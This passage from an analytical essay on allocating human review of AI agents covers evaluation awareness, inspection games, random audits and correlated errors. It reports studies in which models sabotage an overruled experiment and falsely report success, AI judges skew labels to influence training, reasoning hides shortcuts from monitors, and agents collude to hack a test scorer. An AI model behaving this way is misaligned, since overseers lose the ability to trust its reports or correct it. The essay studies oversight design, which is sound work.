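| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows show a roughly thirtyfold improvement, but deception in the realistic conversations only about halved. OpenAI warns that it measured the two kinds of behaviour differently, so the reductions aren't directly comparable. It doesn't fully understand the gap, but one possible reason is that the models knew they were being tested (evaluation awareness).

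To find out whether awareness mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more aware of being tested. So had ordinary training to improve their abilities, which suggests that the problem will grow as models improve.

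Suppose a model acts covertly 13% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 97% of tests, its measured rate is 3% of 13%, or about 0.4%. That is the same rate o3 reached after training, but the hypothetical model's behaviour in real situations hasn't changed. The drop in deception in realistic conversations is evidence that OpenAI's training did more than lower the rate on tests. Still, a company that saw only the 0.4% couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to its own work.

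OpenAI says that training against scheming may either remove it or teach the model to hide it better, and both outcomes look the same from outside. Engineers can keep correcting an ordinary fault until it disappears from their tests, but the same result for scheming wouldn't show that they had removed it.

### How models recognise tests

Models seem to recognise tests by much the same signs as people do. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Needham and colleagues, who found that models' judgements of whether a scenario was authentic correlated strongly with people's. The signs included terms used only in evaluations, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges. A company could remove these from its own tests, though it would have to keep looking for others.

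Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often models mention it in their reasoning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment research blog, did this in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five of 20. No other company's model did so in more than two of 20. These counts can miss a model that suspects a test but doesn't write that down.

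Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its task in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in four of the eight where it didn't. These samples are too small to show a difference in either direction, but they do mean that a company can't correct a test result by assuming that real behaviour is worse by some fixed factor.

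### Sabotage that looks like success

The scenario was set in a simulated AI laboratory that had deployed an agent to run experiments. The agent's instructions described it as the team's "de facto technical lead through competence, not formal appointment", and it had supposedly worked on the project for two months. The team planned to train a model in a way that the agent believed would remove that model's ability to withdraw consent. The agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it.

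In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that openly cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would restart it. Instead, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros. The training ran for three hours and finished normally, but without making the intended change, and the agent reported that the run had succeeded. It disclosed the substitution only after the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

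A company using the error-rate rule would have counted that run as a success. The agent had earned its freedom by doing the job well, as the rule is designed to allow, and its false report would have improved its record further.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action in one of its 20 runs. The other ten models hid nothing in their 200 combined runs, although most of them sometimes intervened openly. By the 3/*n* formula, 200 pooled runs without concealment are compatible with a concealment rate of up to 1.5% in this scenario. For any one of the ten models, 20 runs without concealment are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%.

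Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, so their results don't estimate how often agents sabotage real work. They refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different one might have produced failures in different models. The results do show that a widely available model can do covert damage while producing the usual signs of success.

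### When the judge has a stake

The company might use another AI model to grade its agents' work, since people can't read it all. But the grader can also misreport what the agents did. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was no in every case.

When Claude Mythos Preview, acting as a judge, was told that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models out of such behaviour, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The figure fell to 16.7% when it was told that the *compliant* label would have this effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same each time, so both models were choosing labels partly for their effects.

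Judges from four other companies gave wrong labels in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls under the first prompt. This is weak evidence that they are more trustworthy, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, but it then often declined to give a label. Several Claude judges still gave wrong labels when they had an explicit option to decline, at rates from 4.4% to 26.7%.

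If a grader can tell that its labels will decide how much freedom an agent gets, it may have a reason to bias them. The company could have people regrade a sample of the grader's work, which would reveal the bias but would use some of the human attention the grader was supposed to save.

### Do schemers leave evidence?

Defenders of the error-rate rule can reply that a company has evidence besides outcomes. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning often reveals any scheming. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out its plan to intervene "subtly" before carrying it out. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes a similar case in an agent built from an official tutorial. The agent knowingly broke an explicit rule and concealed this from the user, but discussed the concealment in its reasoning.

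Monitors that read this reasoning have already helped researchers detect cheating during training and learn whether a model knows it is being tested, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*. They can also work outside the laboratory. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gives figures for "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how one is being scored or watched. Human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. A commenter suspects the true rates are higher.

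OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin scheming in seriously harmful ways. A long clean record is stronger evidence against scheming when the model's reasoning is also readable, because a patient schemer would have to keep its plans out of both its reasoning and its actions. Many current models don't seem to do that consistently.

An accident at Google shows how this evidence can deteriorate. During one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

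Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its answers became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

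If the signs in the answers track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. A company that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a 10% drop, even though shortcuts had become about a quarter more common. The number it could not see would have risen from about 11 to 46.

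In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. The model was learning to score well when mentioning shortcuts was penalized, and nothing suggests that it was scheming. But for a company that estimates *p* from what it can observe, the effect is much the same as if the model had been scheming.

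Such pressure may be hard to avoid entirely. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists other things that could make written reasoning less informative, including rewards for brevity and new designs that don't reason in words. The reply is therefore good for many models today, but it depends on written reasoning staying informative, and developers can make it less so by accident.

### The consequence rule and the model's record

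Under the consequence rule, oversight doesn't depend on the model's record. After an agent has made 10,000 perfect database changes, a reviewer still checks the next one, so a scheming model can't escape supervision by building a good record.

Assume for now that reviewers catch every bad action they see. At the first company, the error-rate rule sends all 100 reviews to invoices, so all 20 database changes go ahead unchecked. A scheming agent could do $5 million of harm with one of them and $100 million with all 20. Under the consequence rule, the most harmful unreviewed action is a code edit that could do $2,000 of harm. If every unreviewed action that day were bad, the total harm would be $830,000, less than a fifth of the harm from one bad database change.

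The rule does depend on *L*, and a scheming model may be able to lower that estimate by sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. A schemer that wanted less review would have reason to sandbag in tests of dangerous abilities, where a poor result makes it look harmless, but under the error-rate rule it would have no reason to do so in its ordinary work, because mistakes there would raise *p*. Developers take the possibility seriously. OpenAI made sandbagging a research category in its safety framework in April 2025, and the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

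A company can reduce its exposure to sandbagging by setting *L* according to the systems an agent can reach, not the skills it has shown. An agent with permission to delete the customer database can delete it whether or not it did well on a hacking test. This doesn't settle every case, since a skilled agent may be able to gain access that the company never gave it. (Safety arguments that rest on a model's lack of some ability have the same weakness.)

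### Adversaries respond to defences

Even if *L* is right, a fixed ranking leaves a predictable gap. Under the consequence rule, nobody at the first company ever reviews a customer reply or an invoice. That is reasonable if errors are accidents, because accidents don't shift toward unreviewed work, but a scheming model can deliberately do harm there.

Terrorism analysts argued about this after the September 2001 attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. *Threat* is the probability of an attack, *vulnerability* is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and *consequence* is the harm if it does. The product resembles the expected loss from an AI agent's action, where *p* corresponds to threat and the reviewers' miss rate to vulnerability.

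Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that a defender can't use this formula to decide how to divide resources. One reason is that it doesn't account for the correlations between its three factors. Another is that an intelligent attacker's choice depends on the defence. Guarding one target makes the attacker less likely to choose it and more likely to choose another, so the threat isn't a fixed number that experts can estimate beforehand. Cox recommends working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence for which that response does the least harm.

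Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the usual method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so terrorist attacks and earthquakes are not fundamentally different in this respect. An analyst who learns that attackers study defences can include this in the estimate, just as a geologist includes a newly discovered fault.

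Brown and Cox (2011) answered with examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, the third becomes the most likely attack, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker responded to it. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, any ranking would turn out to be right.

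They also give a numerical case where the attacker never sees the ranking. Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard one target heavily, which saves 900,000 of those lives if that target is attacked, or guard both lightly, which saves 800,000 whichever is attacked. B looks like the attacker's best choice, so the formula recommends guarding B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A when it wouldn't, guarding B saves 540,000 lives on average and guarding both saves 576,000.

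That is an improvement of about 7%, and it disappears if the attacker's research is uninformative. Brown and Cox have shown that the formula can give the wrong answer, but not that the error is usually large. Ezell later objected that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample refutes a general claim, and that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have.

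The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a position closer to Cox's. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break risk into parts, and judged the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. For terrorism, however, it concluded that multiplying the three isn't an adequate way to calculate risk, because each can affect the others. In some grant decisions, it reports, the department had halved the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the results would depend less on assumptions about attackers, which was a small step towards the consequence rule.

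An AI company has some advantages over a counterterrorism agency because it sets the agent's permissions, keeps the logs and can run the same model thousands of times. Ezell's approach therefore has more information to draw on. But an agent that has written most of a company's code may understand that code better than its reviewers do. If so, Brown and Cox's objection applies in full.

### Inspection games

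Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*. An inspector who can't check everything faces someone who may break the rules and who knows how the inspector chooses what to check. Much of the early work, in the 1960s, was about arms-control treaties.

Suppose a company's agents take 100 actions a day in each of two classes. A bad action does $5 million of harm in class A and $4 million in class B. The company can review 100 actions, and its reviewers catch every bad action they review. A scheming model will attempt one bad action. The model knows how many reviews each class gets but not which actions reviewers will pick.

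Under the consequence rule, the company assigns all 100 reviews to class A. The model then acts in class B, which gets no reviews, and does $4 million of harm. The company can do better by splitting its reviews between the classes and choosing at random which actions to review within each.

| Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Expected harm if the model acts in A | Expected harm if the model acts in B |
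|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $0 | $4 million |
| 75 | 25 | $1.25 million | $3 million |
| 56 | 44 | $2.2 million | $2.24 million |
| 50 | 50 | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| 0 | 100 | $5 million | $0 |

The model picks the worse of the two columns, so the company wants the row whose worse figure is lowest. That happens when the two are equal. If *x* is the share of class A that gets reviewed, then 1 − *x* is the share of class B, and the company should solve

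5 × (1 − *x*) = 4 × *x*

which gives *x* = 5/9, or about 56%. The expected harm is then about $2.2 million, a little over half of what the consequence rule allows. The company has no more reviewers than before. It has only stopped telling the model where they won't be.

The benefit of the 56/44 split is larger if the model can try repeatedly. Under the consequence rule, all 100 class B actions could be bad, causing $400 million of harm in a day. Under the split, the company has a 44% chance of catching each bad class B action. If it shuts the agent down the first time it catches one, the model does about $5 million of harm on average before the shutdown.

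When harms differ a great deal, a company can follow the consequence rule against a schemer and lose almost nothing by not randomising. If two classes have harms of *H* and *h*, where *H* is the larger, the best share of reviews for the more harmful class is *H*/(*H* + *h*). At the second company, a bad infrastructure change does $5 million of harm and a bad database change does $50,000. If those were the only two classes that mattered, the best split would send about 99 of the 100 reviews to infrastructure, and the expected harm would be about $49,500, compared with $50,000 under the consequence rule.

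Randomising reviews is also worth considering only if reviewers catch enough of the bad actions they see. If they catch less than 20% in the first example, a bad class A action still does more than $4 million of expected harm even when every review goes to class A. The model can then still do the most harm through class A, so the company gains nothing by moving reviews to class B. Testers in the Claude Code experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is below that threshold.

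The first company can also break ties at random when it chooses which 80 of its 380 code edits to review. If it always reviews the first 80 of the day, a scheming model can avoid review by making its bad edit later. If it picks 80 at random, every edit has a 21% chance of review, and the expected harm from one bad edit falls from $2,000 to about $1,580. The company gives up nothing by doing this, because all the edits have the same *p* and *L*.

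### How likely does scheming have to be?

Guarding against a schemer can mean giving up some protection against honest mistakes. At the second company, where reviewers catch 80% of bad actions, 100 reviews of database changes prevent $20,000 a day in accidental losses, while 100 reviews of infrastructure changes prevent only $4,000. If the model is honest, moving those reviews from database to infrastructure changes therefore costs the company $16,000 a day.

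If a scheming model attempts to sabotage an infrastructure change, having reviewers there reduces the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. The switch pays for itself if the daily chance of an attempt is above $16,000 / $4 million, or 0.4%, which is about one attempt every 250 days.

Few companies would think their current model that dangerous. If the company estimates a 1% chance of a single attempt in the coming year, the daily chance is less than 0.003%, and on these figures it should keep reviewing database changes. An attempt would have to put about $730 million at risk to justify the switch. A loss that large is conceivable, because sabotage can do far more damage than an accident. An accidental fault might take the servers down for a day, while sabotage might destroy the backups too. A company that worries about scheming should therefore estimate *L* from the harm the agent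 could do on purpose, which may be much greater than its figures for accidents.

### Random audits and deterrence

A *random audit* reviews actions chosen by chance, so no class of action is certain to go unchecked. Audits catch some bad actions and may also discourage a model from attempting them.

Suppose a model gains *g*, by its own standards, from a bad action that succeeds, and loses *c* if someone catches it. Let *q* be the chance of being caught. The model expects to gain (1 − *q*) × *g* and to lose *q* × *c*, so the attempt isn't worth making if

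*q* × *c* > (1 − *q*) × *g*

Rearranging gives *q* > *g*/(*g* + *c*). If being caught is as bad for the model as success is good, the company has to catch more than half of all attempts. If being caught is nine times as bad, it has to catch more than 10%.

Reviewers miss some bad actions, so the share of actions reviewed must be larger than the desired chance of catching a bad one. If reviewers catch 80% of the bad actions they review, a 10% chance of catching any given bad action requires reviewing 12.5% of all actions. If they catch 13.6%, it requires reviewing about 74%. If they catch only 5%, even reviewing every action wouldn't be enough.

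The first company can't reach most of these levels across all its work. If it spread its 100 reviews evenly over 1,400 actions, each action would have a 7% chance of being reviewed. Even with perfect reviewers, that would deter a model only if getting caught were more than 13 times as bad for it as success is good. The company would also review only one or two database changes a day instead of all 20.

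The threshold also explains why relaxing supervision is dangerous if a scheming model is patient. Under the error-rate rule with a cut-off, *q* falls as the model's record improves. If the model waits long enough, *q* drops below *g*/(*g* + *c*), and misbehaving becomes worthwhile. In the top tier, the consequence rule keeps *q* as high as its reviewers can make it, however good the model's record is, but it leaves *q* at zero in the lower tiers. Random audits would raise *q* above zero there too.

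It isn't clear that AI models make decisions this way, though there is some evidence that oversight affects them. *Why do models task game* finds that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability influence whether it does a task properly or only satisfies the grader. OpenAI's experiments also found that models act covertly less often when they think they are being tested. A company can't use either result to work out *g* and *c* for its own model.

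A company can retrain or replace a model that it catches, but it will probably replace the model within months anyway. A model that expects this has little to lose by making an attempt. As the loss from being caught, *c*, approaches zero, the chance of detection needed to deter the model approaches 100%. Deterrence then fails, and the company has to rely on stopping bad actions. Control evaluations don't require guessing at the model's motives, because they assume it is hostile and test whether the safeguards around it hold.

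Even if random audits don't deter a scheming model, they provide information about the actions that go unreviewed under the consequence rule. If the first company gave up ten of its 80 code reviews and spent the time on actions picked at random from the lower tiers, it could check about 200 customer replies and invoices a month. It would learn roughly how often these go wrong, and it might notice if an agent had begun to misuse them.

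If reviewers catch 80% of bad actions, reviewing a code edit prevents $96 of accidental loss on average, and reviewing a randomly chosen reply or invoice prevents about $9. Moving ten reviews a day from code edits to random replies and invoices would therefore cost the company only about $870 a day. Moving all 80 would cost about $7,000 a day, and a schemer could then make a bad code edit with no risk of review.

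## What happens when errors are correlated?

Copies of a model have the same training, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Different models also make some of the same mistakes, and so do models and their reviewers. A company's estimates of *p*, *L* and the catch rate can therefore be right for single actions and still mislead it about a whole day's work.

### Copies that fail together

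Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each doing one task a day with a 0.1% chance of error. On average, one task a day goes wrong, whether the copies fail independently or all fail together on one day in 1,000.

If 1,000 failures cause exactly 1,000 times as much loss as one, the expected loss is the same whether failures are independent or correlated. But many losses grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose 1,000 systems fail at once and one repair team needs an hour to fix each. The first system is down for one hour, the second for two, and so on, for a total of 500,500 hours of downtime.

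Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures. If all the copies fail together, the harm is 1,000² = 1,000,000 units on one day in 1,000, or 1,000 units a day on average. If they fail independently, most days have zero or one failure and a few have two or three, so the harm averages about 2 units a day.

Both rules treat the two cases alike if they score each task separately, because in both cases the average error rate is 0.1% and a single failure does one unit of harm.

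Testing can also miss the difference. After 100 days without an error, the company has 100,000 clean tasks, and the 3/*n* formula puts the error rate below 0.003%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent. If the copies always fail together, the company has effectively made only 100 observations, and the bound is 3%.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. To describe them, score each copy 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the scores of any two copies. It is 0 if the copies fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With *N* copies, the expected square of the number of failures is

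(*N* × *p*)² + *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

The last factor also determines how much the copies' combined opinion is worth. Averaging *N* independent judgements divides the variance of the error by *N*. Correlation multiplies the variance of that average by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*, so *N* correlated judgements reduce the variance only as much as this number of independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

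Statisticians call this the *effective sample size*. For ten agents with *ρ* = 0.68, it is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more agents can never raise the effective sample size above 1/*ρ*, which here is about 1.5.

| *ρ* | Expected harm per day, 1,000 copies | Effective number, 10 agents | Effective number, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
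| 0.4 | 401 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 681 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the expected harm about fiftyfold.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure of 0.68, which is the average correlation between copies of the same model across four families of small models. In the main experiment, copies of one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of copies rose from five to 40.

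Part of the cause seems to be training a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. But the questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have inflated all these figures. The correlation of 0.68 may not apply to copies of a current model writing code, particularly when errors are rare.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides a direct example of an average hiding correlation. Groups of nine agents shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. The prompts gave the agents in a group either the same number or a different number each. With the model Sol, the average choice barely changed: agents requested resource A 160 times out of 216 when they had the same number and 158 times out of 216 when they had different numbers. But with different numbers,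 the agents stopped all making that choice at the same time, and nine of 24 groups completed all eight jobs, compared with none of the 24 groups with a common number.

### Different models, same mistakes

A company might try to avoid shared failures by using models from several developers. Software engineers had a similar idea in the 1970s, called *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority output.

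Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work with one another. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight of the 27 failed. The students also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

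In a follow-up study, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the programs would do little to reduce such failures. Still, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work by Hatton found several versions can be useful without being independent. Suppose two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million runs. If they actually fail together once in 10,000 runs, that is 100 times as often, but still only a tenth as often as one program fails alone.

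AI models also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 13% and 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline. But more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

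Kim and colleagues also used 20 models to rate CVs, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes. But when models share a mistake, the firms using them wrongly reject the same person, and no single firm could see this in its own records.

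Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, therefore counts only the agreement beyond that. Like Fleiss' kappa, it divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be, but chance agreement here means the agreement between two *independent* models with the same accuracies. On questions with *m* options, models with accuracies *a* and *b* would agree by chance with probability

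*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) / (*m* − 1)

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. They would both be right on 81% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree about 81.3% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time instead, their score on CAPA, which measures agreement beyond that chance level, is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues calculate CAPA from the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so a small difference in confidence doesn't count as complete disagreement. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

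Correlated errors are a problem for the error-rate rule. As models improve, the error rate *p* falls and the company relaxes supervision, but the remaining errors may be ones that other models would also make. A backup model from another developer would then help less than its own error rate suggests.

Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated, though these correlations are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3 and describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

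The correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how many flaws they share. Spiro measures an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If two perfect forecasters both gave a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors would be identical on every toss. Some of the correlation therefore comes from outcomes that nobody could have predicted.

Knowing in advance which models fail differently would help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured similarities in the ordinary writing of 38 models by compressing pairs of answers with a standard file-compression method. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they have patterns in common. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this similarity that came merely from using the same characters,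 then checked whether the rest predicted shared failures on ten separate benchmarks.

Models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures, but the relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not clearly predict shared failures. Shared failure beyond chance fell by about half, from 0.167 in the most similar pairs to 0.086 in the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. A company could use this test to shortlist models, but not to establish that they fail independently.

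### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Shared mistakes do the most harm to oversight when the reviewer makes them too. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Judges in general gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

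Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

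The best judge in Kohli's panel did about as well as the whole panel, or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, the panel outperformed every individual judge, even though its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. A panel can be worth using, but agreement among its judges is a poor reason to skip human review.

Stronger judges still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

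Correlated errors can make a second check much less effective. If two judges have the same error rate *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is *p* + *ρ* × (1 − *p*). With *p* = 8% and *ρ* = 0.56, this is about 60%. The second judge would therefore correct only about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

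People and AI checkers may also share blind spots. In the Claude Code experiment, testers were even less likely than usual to stop a dangerous command when the automated check had missed it, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both.

### When agents influence one another

Errors can also become correlated when agents communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

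Many of these agents shared a problem: the test had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. By communicating, they could divide up the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and METR concludes that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that an internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The exact counts are uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents were often unreliable.

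A company that tested these agents one at a time would have underestimated the risk. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a way around some restriction. Among 1,200 isolated agents, about one would do so. If that agent can tell the others how, all 1,200 may do it, although the rate measured in isolated agents would still be 0.1%. The consequence rule also fails here if it scores each agent by what it could do alone.

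Communication can also make agents less careful without any of them trying to cheat. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch nearly all cases and keep costs low, but they couldn't do both. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all copies of the same model.

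With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only three points lower on safety. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the team on a different task.

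Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, where each team member leaves a problem for someone else to handle. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage was about 24 points, but it fell to about four once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news task. The study used only Claude models.

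Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people. Teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, compared with 64% when one agent served everyone. Adding a team leader improved results here too, for teams of every size.

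The sepsis experiment shows a gap in any rule that ranks actions separately. Each coder's part can do what the manager asked, and a reviewer can reasonably approve all eight, but the assembled program still sends sick patients home. The company needs to review the assembled program as a separate item.

### Scoring groups and limiting exposure

A company can account for correlated errors by scoring together all the actions that a single fault could affect, such as those that share a model version, instructions or a data source. It would then estimate the harm if the whole group went wrong. The first company's customer replies would form one group, with an estimated harm of $180,000 a day.

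Correlation also makes each review more informative. If all the replies are wrong on the same day, a reviewer who reads a few of them can discover the problem and stop the rest. The company can use this by setting an *exposure limit*, the most harm a group of actions may do before somebody checks one of them. If the limit is $20,000, the company divides the day's work into batches that could each do at most that much harm, and a reviewer checks one randomly chosen action from each batch before the agents carry out the batch.

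| Type of action | Number per day | Harm per error | Batch size | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer's question | 900 | $200 | 100 | 9 |
| Edit an internal tool's code | 380 | $2,000 | 10 | 38 |
| Enter a scanned invoice | 100 | $500 | 40 | 3 |
| Change the live database | 20 | $5 million | 1 | 20 |

This takes 70 reviews. The other 30 can go to more code edits, bringing their total to 68, compared with 80 under the consequence rule. If reviewers catch 80% of bad actions and errors are independent, the change costs the company about $940 a day in errors it would otherwise have prevented. If customer replies instead all go wrong together on 2% of days, the change cuts the loss on such a day from $180,000 to about $5,000, saving an average of about $3,500 a day over all days.

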